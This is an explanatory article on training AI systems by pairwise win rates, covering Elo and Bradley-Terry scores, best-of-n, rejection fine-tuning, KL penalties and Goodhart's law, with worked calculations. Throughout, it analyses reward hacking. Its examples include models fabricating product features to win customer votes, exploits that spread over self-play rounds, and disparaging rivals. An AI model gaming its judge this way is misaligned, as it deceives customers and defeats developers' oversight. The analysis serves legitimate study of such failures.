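# Training AI systems to beat a rival: win rates, Goodhart's law and harmful side effects

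## What a win rate measures and how models are trained on it

Developers often rank and train AI systems through contests. Two systems respond to the same request, and a judge picks one response. A system's score is the share of contests it wins. For example, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of language models that compete for customers, voters and readers, includes several sales pitches for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch case. One pitch doesn't mention the material. Another praises the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description given to the model never mentions silicone. A customer who reads two such pitches and says which makes her more likely to buy has judged one contest.

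Answers like hers are easy to collect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that for a quality such as tone there is rarely a single correct response for a model to imitate. But the developer presumably wants a pitch that both sells the case and describes it accurately. The customer's choice is decent evidence of how well a pitch sells, but hardly any evidence of its accuracy unless she has the product description.

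### The win rate and its three arguments

The win rate turns single picks into a score. Take a set of prompts (the requests that both systems receive). For each prompt, let system A and system B each produce an output, and note the probability that judge J prefers A's. The win rate of A against B is the average of that probability over the prompts and over the outputs that the two systems might produce:

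$$W(A, B; J) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{b \sim B(x)}\big[P_J(a \text{ beats } b \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, a and b are the outputs, and each 𝔼 is an average. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the definition in this form in *Preference learning made easy* and call the opponent the "anchor". The definition averages over outputs because a language model draws its output at random from a distribution, so the same prompt may produce a sober pitch one time and a boastful one the next. In practice, evaluators sample outputs from both systems, have the judge compare them, and count the wins.

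A win rate depends on the system, the opponent and the judge. (It also depends on the prompts, but comparisons usually hold them fixed.) An invented example shows how much the opponent and judge can change the win rate of the same system. Suppose system A claims silicone in 60% of its pitches for the watch case and doesn't mention the material in the rest, while the opponent never mentions it. Customers prefer a silicone pitch to a plain one 70% of the time, and they split evenly between two pitches of the same kind. A's win rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%. Against an opponent that always claims silicone, it is 42%. Against the first opponent, but with a judge who has read the product description and picks the silicone pitch over the plain one only 20% of the time, it is 32% (own calculation). A "62% win rate" therefore means very little unless the opponent and judge are specified.

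### Ties, excess win rate and Elo points

A tie counts as half a win. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an output 1 point if its score is higher than its rival's, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if its score is lower. A's win rate against B and B's win rate against A therefore add up to 100%, and a system matched against itself has a win rate of exactly 50%.

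The rule also discards information. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which estimates ratings from 1,795,852 contests between language models, counts a vote of "both are bad" as half a win for each side, the same as an ordinary tie. Two terrible answers can therefore affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones.

A win rate of 50% means no advantage, so El and Zou report the excess win rate, which is the win rate minus 50 percentage points. They asked people to choose between sales pitches from the same model before and after training. People picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, which is a win rate of 56.2% and an excess win rate of 6.2 points.

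With dozens of systems, a table of every pair's win rate becomes unwieldy, and leaderboards compress it into one number per system. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each system a strength β and sets the probability that system i beats system j at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Only the difference in strength matters. Leaderboards then convert the strengths to Elo ratings, familiar from competitive chess. On the Elo scale, a lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), with ties again worth half. In an example from *GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform for comparing generative models, a model rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64% of the time. Solving for Δ gives Δ = 400 × log₁₀(W/(1 − W)), where W is the expected score, so the 56.2% in El and Zou's human test corresponds to a lead of about 43 Elo points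 (own calculation).

Elo's original method updates the ratings after every match, so the order of the matches affects the result. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the matches at once, which is why *GenAI Arena* adopted it, following *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a website where people choose between the answers of rival developers' models. Both methods make a strong assumption by giving each system a single number. Zhang and Ranganath calculate that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C about 77.8% of the time, but real judges need not choose that way.

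### Three ways to train on wins

In the simplest method, best-of-n, the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs to the same prompt, has the judge score each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. Comparing that output with a fresh one from the same model involves n + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the best. The best-of-n side has n of them, so it wins n times out of n + 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit, and ties bring the win rate below it. In their smallest example, the model has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, which are equally likely. However large n grows, the win rate never passes 75%, because the plain model also produces the good output half the time and forces a tie.

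Selection shifts the distribution of outputs away from that of the reference policy, the original model. This shift is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 4 the win rate can reach 80% at a divergence of no more than 0.64, and with n = 16 it can reach 94% at no more than 1.84 (own calculation). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that, in the idealised case without ties, no other method can beat these win rates by as much as one percentage point at the same divergence. All these figures assume that the same scorer selects the outputs and judges the wins. Under another judge the win rate could be much lower.

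Best-of-n costs n outputs for every answer, forever. Rejection fine-tuning pays the cost once, by training the model to imitate its own winners. In El and Zou's version it runs as follows:

1. For each product description, the model writes two pitches, each preceded by a passage of reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by the language model GPT-4o mini under different personas, compare the two and vote.
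3. The experimenters keep the majority's choice together with its reasoning, and throw the other pitch away.
4. They fine-tune the model to make the kept text more probable, given the product description.

The model is never told why a pitch won, so training makes whatever the winning pitches have in common more frequent, whether or not it caused the win. Suppose a model claims silicone in half its pitches, and the invented customers from before cast one vote per pair. After one full round, the claim appears in 60% of the pitches, but the new model beats the old one only 52% of the time (own calculation). Such a small gain is typical of the method. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the expected improvement depends on how much the judge's preference varies among the model's own outputs, so a model gains nothing if the judge likes all its outputs equally.

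Reinforcement learning also uses the losing outputs. Each output the model produces gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. A pairwise judge only picks the better of two outputs, so its picks must first be converted into numbers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established solution, inserts a second model in between. Liu and colleagues describe the steps. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, so that differences in score predict people's picks under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to maximise

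$$\text{reward} - \tau \times \text{KL divergence from the reference policy}$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

A newer solution uses the win rate itself as the reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a plain version among its baselines. The model writes several answers to one query, a judge compares every pair, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average reward, so an answer gains probability only by doing better than the others in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that when rewards depend on the group in this way, the algorithm trains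 every answer to beat the others in a zero-sum tournament. The group's average win rate is always 50%, however good or bad the answers are, so developers can't use it to tell whether the model is improving during training.

### Baselines, rivals and copies

The opponent in these procedures can be a frozen baseline, a rival's model or a copy of the system being trained, and the win rate changes differently against each.

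A frozen baseline is usually the reference policy. Because it doesn't change, the win rate can rise towards 100%, and early and late figures from training are comparable. El and Zou measure their trained models this way. The risk is that a system may learn to exploit patterns in that one opponent's outputs.

A developer doesn't control when rivals change their models. On *Chatbot Arena*, the public example, a developer's win rate can fall because a competitor has released a better model, even though the developer's own model hasn't changed.

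*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tests self-play, in which the opponent is always the current version of the model. A model's win rate against a perfect copy of itself is 50% by definition, so its progress can only be measured against a third system. In Zhang and Ranganath's view, training becomes a game rather than an optimisation when the opponent also trains to win.

Many projects use one kind of opponent in training and another in evaluation. In rejection fine-tuning and in the group tournament, outputs of the same model compete with each other during training, and the developer may afterwards report a win rate against a frozen baseline.

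### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the developer wants from the system. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the developer uses in its place, such as a win rate. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their model, a system has possible states s, and the person in charge cares about a goal G(s) but knows too little to act on it directly. They act on a proxy M(s) instead, in the simplest case by accepting only states where M(s) reaches some threshold. Best-of-n works in much the same way, with the judge's score as M.

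The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Among pitches that nobody has optimised, the ones customers prefer may well be the more informative ones. Training on customers' picks puts pressure on this regularity.

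In machine learning the resulting failure goes by the name of reward hacking: raising the proxy in a way that fails or damages the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the average reward that a policy (a way of behaving) earns under one reward function, and J₂ what it earns under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

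$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the intended objective, then moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but gives a worse result on the intended objective. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

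Such omissions can stop being harmless when more policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This result applies to a win rate against a frozen opponent, because each output then has a fixed reward, which is its chance of beating that opponent. In the example with the invented customers, a model that goes from never claiming silicone to always claiming it raises its win rate against the plain opponent from 50% to 70%, but every one of its pitches now contains an unsupported claim.

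This theorem guarantees that some harmful way to raise the win rate exists, but not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For a model trained to beat its own reference policy, this means checking whether the trained model does worse on the intended objective than the reference policy it beats.

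A win rate can be a safer training target than a raw score. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of models that generate images from text, training directly on a reward model's scores made the pictures drift towards a dark style. Converting the same scores into pairwise win rates and training on those reduced the drift substantially. Both runs used the same reward model, so the improvement came from the switch to comparison, at least for this one kind of reward hacking.

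Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse.

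## How winning a comparison differs from being good

A system can win most of its comparisons and still be the worse system, even if the judge always picks the better output. A win rate measures how often a system's output beats one opponent's. It doesn't measure how much better the winning output was, how the outputs affected people outside the comparison, or whether the opponent was any good.

### Small wins and large losses

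Suppose an assistant answers slightly better than its opponent on 90% of prompts and disastrously worse on the other 10%. A judge who always picks the better answer gives the assistant a win rate of 90%, or a lead of about 380 Elo points, no matter how bad the disasters are. If each slight improvement is worth +1 to the user and each disaster −20, the average difference in value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so users would be better off with the opponent (own calculation).

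*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* explains that if a judge always prefers the output with the higher reward, comparisons reveal the reward only up to a monotone transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order. The judge makes the same picks whether the disaster lowers the reward by 20 or by 2.

A hesitant judge reveals slightly more about how much the answers differ in quality. If the judge's picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula and these values are the differences in strength, a lead of 1 wins only 73% of the time and a deficit of 20 almost never wins. The assistant's win rate then drops to 66%, still a comfortable victory (own calculation). However bad an answer is, it can lose only one comparison.

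Reward models partly solve this problem. Zhang and Ranganath point out that, under Bradley-Terry, training on average reward is equivalent to applying log(p/(1 − p)) to each preference probability p before averaging. This turns the probabilities back into +1 and −20, and the average is −1.1 again. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. At a deficit of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a deficit of 20, about once in 485 million (own calculation). Nobody compares a pair of answers that often, so a bad answer and a catastrophic one look the same in the data.

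The simpler training methods ignore how large a win is. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends on the judge's scores only through their ranks. They also calculate that with n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking, so noise there matters a great deal. In El and Zou's version of rejection fine-tuning, a pitch that wins 11 votes to 9 enters the training data on the same terms as one that wins 20 to 0.

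Harm to people outside the comparison counts for even less. Suppose a sales pitch falsely claims that a rival shop's watch cases scratch the glass. The customer buys a case from the seller, is happy with it, and would choose the same pitch again. If she gains 1 and the rival shop loses 3, the pitch wins even though the total change is −2, because the shop has no vote. A judge who knows about the shop and cares about it could vote against the pitch, but the harm would again count in the win rate as no more than one lost comparison.

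Zhang and Ranganath prove that only the win rate and its close variants, which first apply some increasing function to each preference probability, meet two conditions for an evaluation built on preference data. The evaluation must score an output higher when the judge is more likely to prefer it, and it must weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. They conclude that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter "based on preference data alone". But preference data doesn't include the shop's losses and hardly reflects the size of a disaster, so a developer who cares about either has to measure it some other way.

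### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In the watch-case example, one system scored 62% against one opponent and 42% against another. Changing the opponent can change the order of the systems as well as their scores.

Suppose 100 customers compare three pitches, A, B and C. Twenty customers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, twenty rank them B, C, A, and twenty rank them C, A, B. The other forty like all three equally. Between A and B, 40 customers prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 have no preference, so A's win rate is 60%, counting ties as half a win. By the same count, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time (own calculation). Each customer's preferences are consistent, but combining them produces a cycle, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

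| Opponent | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose model A beats model B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. A developer who always trains against the latest model could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C. Each win is worth about 70 Elo points, so the developer could claim a total gain of about 211 points despite ending up with the original model (own calculation).

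In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model judge makes picks that don't fit any consistent ranking. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline. For each instruction, the judge compared every pair of answers from three models. GPT-4-Turbo's picks were inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when the three models were clearly unequal, and on about 8% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's picks were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models were compared. Tossing a coin for every pair would give inconsistent picks 25% of the time (own calculation), so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

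Part of the cause is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order didn't change its picks. Letting the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

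Most of this inconsistency disappears in overall win rates. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no three whose overall win rates formed a cycle when they averaged results over both orders of the two answers. A few cycles appeared when they used a single random order instead. Even with averaging, the win rates didn't fit a consistent scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a consistent scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

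Such small departures can change the rankings on a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models held the same rank throughout. They propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This modestly raised the rank correlation with *Chatbot Arena*'s human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

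The evidence supports the view that full cycles between finished models are rare, but it covers only two judges that are now old, one set of instructions, and models that nobody had trained to beat each other. Training is a harsher test because it selects for outputs that beat one particular opponent, so it could still produce cycles that don't appear among these 20 models.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the judge's picks follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the same system has the highest possible win rate against every opponent, although the rate itself depends on the opponent. There can also be a clear best choice when preferences contain cycles. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four outputs, in which three beat each other in a circle and the fourth beats each of them 75% of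 the time. The fourth is the right choice, and training directly on the win rate selects it in the paper's experiment.

### Making the opponent worse

A win depends on the difference between two outputs, so a system can win more often either by improving its own output or by making its opponent's worse. In the Bradley-Terry formula, either raising the system's strength by half a point or lowering its opponent's by half a point is enough alone to turn an even contest into a 62% win rate (own calculation).

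Economists have studied this problem in firms that pay by rank, where whoever produces more gets the promotion, regardless of the size of the lead. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed that such a tournament can motivate workers as effectively as paying them by output. In 1989 Lazear added that workers in a tournament can hinder each other, and argued that this gives firms a reason to keep the pay gap between direct competitors small.

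In this invented example, two workers compete for a promotion that goes to whoever produces more. Each produces 10 units on average, with some luck on both sides. One of them can spend an afternoon either raising her own output to 11 or lowering her colleague's to 9. Her lead is 1 unit either way, so her chance of promotion is the same, but the firm gets 21 units in the first case and 19 in the second. If both workers hinder each other, each produces 9 and has a 50% chance of promotion, the same as if neither had done so, but the firm has lost 2 units.

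The risk of sabotage in AI training depends on whether the system can interfere with its opponent. In a standard comparison, two models answer separately and neither can change the other's text, so training cannot reward sabotage. But agents in a shared market or game can block each other's moves, and a model that writes for a judge can disparage the competing product instead of describing its own. The developer can also choose a weak baseline.

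When both sides train to win, the plain win rate makes the contest constant-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Zhang and Ranganath point out that other scoring rules, such as the logarithm of the win probability, don't have this property, and that serving people's preferences isn't inherently constant-sum. But a logarithmic score still rises when the opponent gets worse, so switching to it would not by itself remove the incentive to sabotage.

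### A score with a ceiling

A win rate can't exceed 100%. This limits how far training on it can push a model, and the limit can be calculated.

This analysis of best-of-n assumes that the judge ranks all possible outputs to a prompt without ties. It describes each output by u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that it beats. For a single draw from the reference policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹. An output at u beats a fresh draw with probability u, so averaging u over this density gives the win rate of n/(n + 1) again.

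The KL divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one has become. That factor is the same n uⁿ⁻¹:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The factor is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. Best-of-16 can therefore make an output at most 16 times as likely as before, however highly the judge rates it.

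Language models have a finite vocabulary, so ties do occur, but they usually lower the win rate only slightly. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the win rate falls short of n/(n + 1) by at most (n − 1)δ/2. With n = 16 and δ = 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 0.75 percentage points (own calculation).

Training with a KL penalty has a similar limit. Write w(y) for the chance that output y beats the opponent, and τ for the strength of the penalty as before (many papers call it β). For a given prompt, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

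$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[w(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate, and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{w(y)/\tau}\big]$$

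Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that only π* maximizes the objective by substituting π* into it, which gives τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*.

Now let the opponent be the reference policy and assume a strict ranking again, so that w(y) is just u. Then Z = τ(e^(1/τ) − 1), as *BoNBoN Alignment* works out, and the best output of all becomes more likely by a factor of

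$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau}-1)} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}$$

With τ = 0.1, the cap is 10. Outputs that beat more than about 77% of the reference policy's outputs gain probability, and the rest lose it. The new policy beats the reference policy 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.30, almost exactly matching best-of-9 (own calculation).

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues favour training on win rates mainly because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. They consider two outputs that start out equally likely, where the judge always prefers one. Under Bradley-Terry, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, so the standard objective drives the loser's probability to zero, however strong the penalty for departing from the starting model. With training on the win rate, the penalty still has an effect, and the winner's probability is 62% at a penalty strength of τ = 1 and 99.3%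 at τ = 0.1 (own calculation from their formula).

Small samples often look unanimous even when preferences are not. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time (own calculation). In toy experiments with three outputs, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, always converged on a single output, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their win-rate method stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably safer than the theory implies, because in practice the reward model never learns the infinite rewards that unanimous preferences imply.

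Once a system wins nearly always, its win rate no longer shows whether it is getting better or worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of outputs as normally distributed and prove that a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This bound keeps growing after the win rate levels off. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-1,000 raises the bound from 1.9 to 3.4 standard deviations, while the win rate rises only from 94.1% to 99.9% (own calculation).

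### An exploit over several rounds

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs use some trick that beats every other output. It might be a fabricated product feature that customers can't resist. The judge ranks all the outputs strictly, with the tricks at the top, and training finds the exact optimum at τ = 0.1. If the trick's share of outputs was p, one round of training raises it to

$$p' = \frac{1 - e^{-p/\tau}}{1 - e^{-1/\tau}}$$

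This comes from adding up the growth factors over the top share p of the ranking. The trick's share of outputs rises from 0.1% to about 1%, consistent with the cap of 10. Repeating the same training changes nothing, because the optimum against a fixed reference policy and a fixed opponent stays the same.

Many developers don't keep the starting model and the rival fixed. After each round, they take the trained model as the new starting point and train it to beat itself. The cap applies separately to each round, so the trick's share goes from 1% to about 9.5%, then 61%, then 99.8% (own calculation), even though every round stays within the cap.

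It is worth separating the two changes, because a developer can make one without the other. These are the trick's shares after the second round, under the same assumptions (own calculation):

| What the developer updates after round one | Share of outputs using the trick after round two |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| Only the reference policy | 2.0% |
| Only the opponent | 8.4% |
| Both | 9.5% |

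Most of the growth comes from the new opponent. Many ordinary outputs have a good win rate against the original model, so the extra probability is spread across them. Most of those outputs lose to the improved model, and the extra probability goes to the few that still win. A developer who keeps the original reference policy for safety but trains against the latest model therefore gets much less protection than they would expect from the fixed penalty.

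These figures depend heavily on assuming that the judge ranks outputs strictly. If the judge prefers the trick but is indifferent among ordinary outputs, no good ordinary outputs compete with the trick. The cap then rises from 1/τ to e^(1/(2τ)), about 148 at τ = 0.1, and the trick reaches 13% of outputs after one round and 96% after two if both the reference and the opponent move (own calculation). So an exploit spreads fastest on prompts where the judge has no other reason to prefer one answer over another.

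Actual training usually falls short of the optimum. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model directly on its win rate against the original model, and at τ = 0.1 it won between 54% and 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and on how they estimated the judge's preferences. The theoretical 90% isn't a fair target because it assumes a judge that gives strict verdicts, while theirs gave probabilities. But they found that how well the optimisation succeeded predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective or penalty did. An exploit would probably spread more slowly in practice than in the calculation, at least while optimisation is this unreliable. Their experiments kept the opponent fixed, so they don't test the faster growth that a changing opponent would allow.

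## Regressional and extremal Goodhart: luck and extrapolation in choosing winners

Keeping only the best-scoring output from a batch can make the score a misleading proxy for quality, even though the developer changes neither the outputs nor the judge. The winner may owe part of its score to luck, which is regressional Goodhart. Or it may be so unlike the outputs used to check the judge that a high score no longer indicates quality, which is extremal Goodhart.

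Manheim and Garrabrant group regressional and extremal Goodhart together because both arise from selection alone. Selection narrows down the states that could have occurred anyway, while an intervention changes a state directly, for example by adding a claim to a finished pitch. Best-of-n is pure selection. Rejection fine-tuning resembles evolutionary selection, which they also mention, where the survivors of one generation determine the character of the next.

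### Luck in the winning score

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart is M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is random noise. Let G and X be independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_G² and σ_X², and measure each variable from its average. The expected value of G for a given M then takes a few lines to derive.

Choose a number λ so that G − λM is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of the two is σ_G² − λ(σ_G² + σ_X²), which is zero when λ = σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_X²). When normal variables of this kind are uncorrelated they are also independent, so the average of G − λM stays at zero whatever M turns out to be. Therefore

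$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, m$$

Suppose the noise in a judge's scores varies as much as the true quality of the pitches, so the fraction is one half. The winner of a best-of-16 then scores 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average pitch, but its true quality is only 1.25 above. With best-of-1,000, the score is 4.6 above average and the quality 2.3 (own calculation). Selecting harder still produces better pitches, but it also widens the gap between score and quality, so a developer who treats the winning score as the true quality overestimates her success by more.

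Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact proxy also selects for its error. It is also fairly harmless here, because the expected value of the goal always rises with the proxy, though that depends on the normal distribution.

### When large errors are common

Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Under a power law, the probability density of an error of size x falls only as x^(−β). With β = 4, errors larger than 10x are a thousand times rarer than errors larger than x, so they can still turn up when a developer draws many outputs.

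*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how this affects the correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. When goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation among these candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation remains useful until selection is stricter than about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹ (own calculation from the paper's formula).

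With a goal between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, the correlation turns negative. For a threshold m high enough that nobody passes without a large error, the expected score of a candidate that has passed and has goal value g is

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge m,\, G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

This falls as g rises. A bad candidate needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the amount by which an error exceeds the required minimum tends to grow in proportion to that minimum. With β = 4 and a threshold of 10, the worst candidates that pass have an average score of 15, while the best average 14.5 (own calculation), so picking the highest score among those that pass favours the worst candidates.

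As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises and then drops back to the average of unselected candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the drop starts when the selected share falls to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this estimate, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal should not be used to select less than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. I would not apply these figures everywhere, though.

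When the goal follows a power law too, the correlation in one example turned negative only once selection reached about one candidate in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy stays excellent, because an extreme score usually belongs to an exceptional candidate.

Selection can lower the expected value of the goal when errors depend on the goal, whereas independent errors can at worst make selection useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. A judge who is mostly sound but erratic about fabricated claims would make errors of this kind.

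Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and sort the outcomes by where the goal ends up:

| Form | Correlation among top candidates | Expected goal under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
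| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

These labels differ from those in the 2024 paper, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the case of a bounded goal with power-law error "strong" because the correlation turns negative. Under the 2025 definitions, the same case is weak because the expected goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

When the goal and the error are normally distributed, Goodhart's law takes the benign form even if they depend on each other, provided the goal varies more than the error. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the expected goal grows as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. This fraction can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and has a strong enough negative correlation with it. But a + c is also the covariance between proxy and goal before any selection, so a developer could spot such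 a proxy in ordinary data (own inference).

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when their tail parameter is 3, and to a sixteenth when it is 5, which is a lighter tail (own calculation). The damage therefore depends on which candidates have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

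### Wins instead of scores

Counting wins instead of scores ignores how large the judge's errors are, which protects averages from heavy-tailed errors. If a judge mistakenly gives one answer in a hundred a score of 1,000, the system's average score rises by 10 points, but its win rate rises by at most one percentage point (own calculation).

Using win rates also helps in training with a KL penalty. The trick from the previous section made up 0.1% of outputs and beat all others. If its raw score were 20 standard deviations above average, training on raw scores at τ = 0.1 would give it practically all the probability, while one round of training on win rates would give it about 1% (own calculation).

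Replacing scores with wins does not help best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where true quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the quality of the selected output approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average of a random draw. All three results also hold for wins, because the ranking is the same.

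In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues found the predicted decline in quality for clearly heavy-tailed errors at every correlation between score and quality they tried. A higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. When the tail was only slightly heavier than that of a normal distribution, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must fall at some larger n.

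Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for worse outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can then do worse than random selection. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a judge that is accurate on typical pairs may still choose poor winners.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

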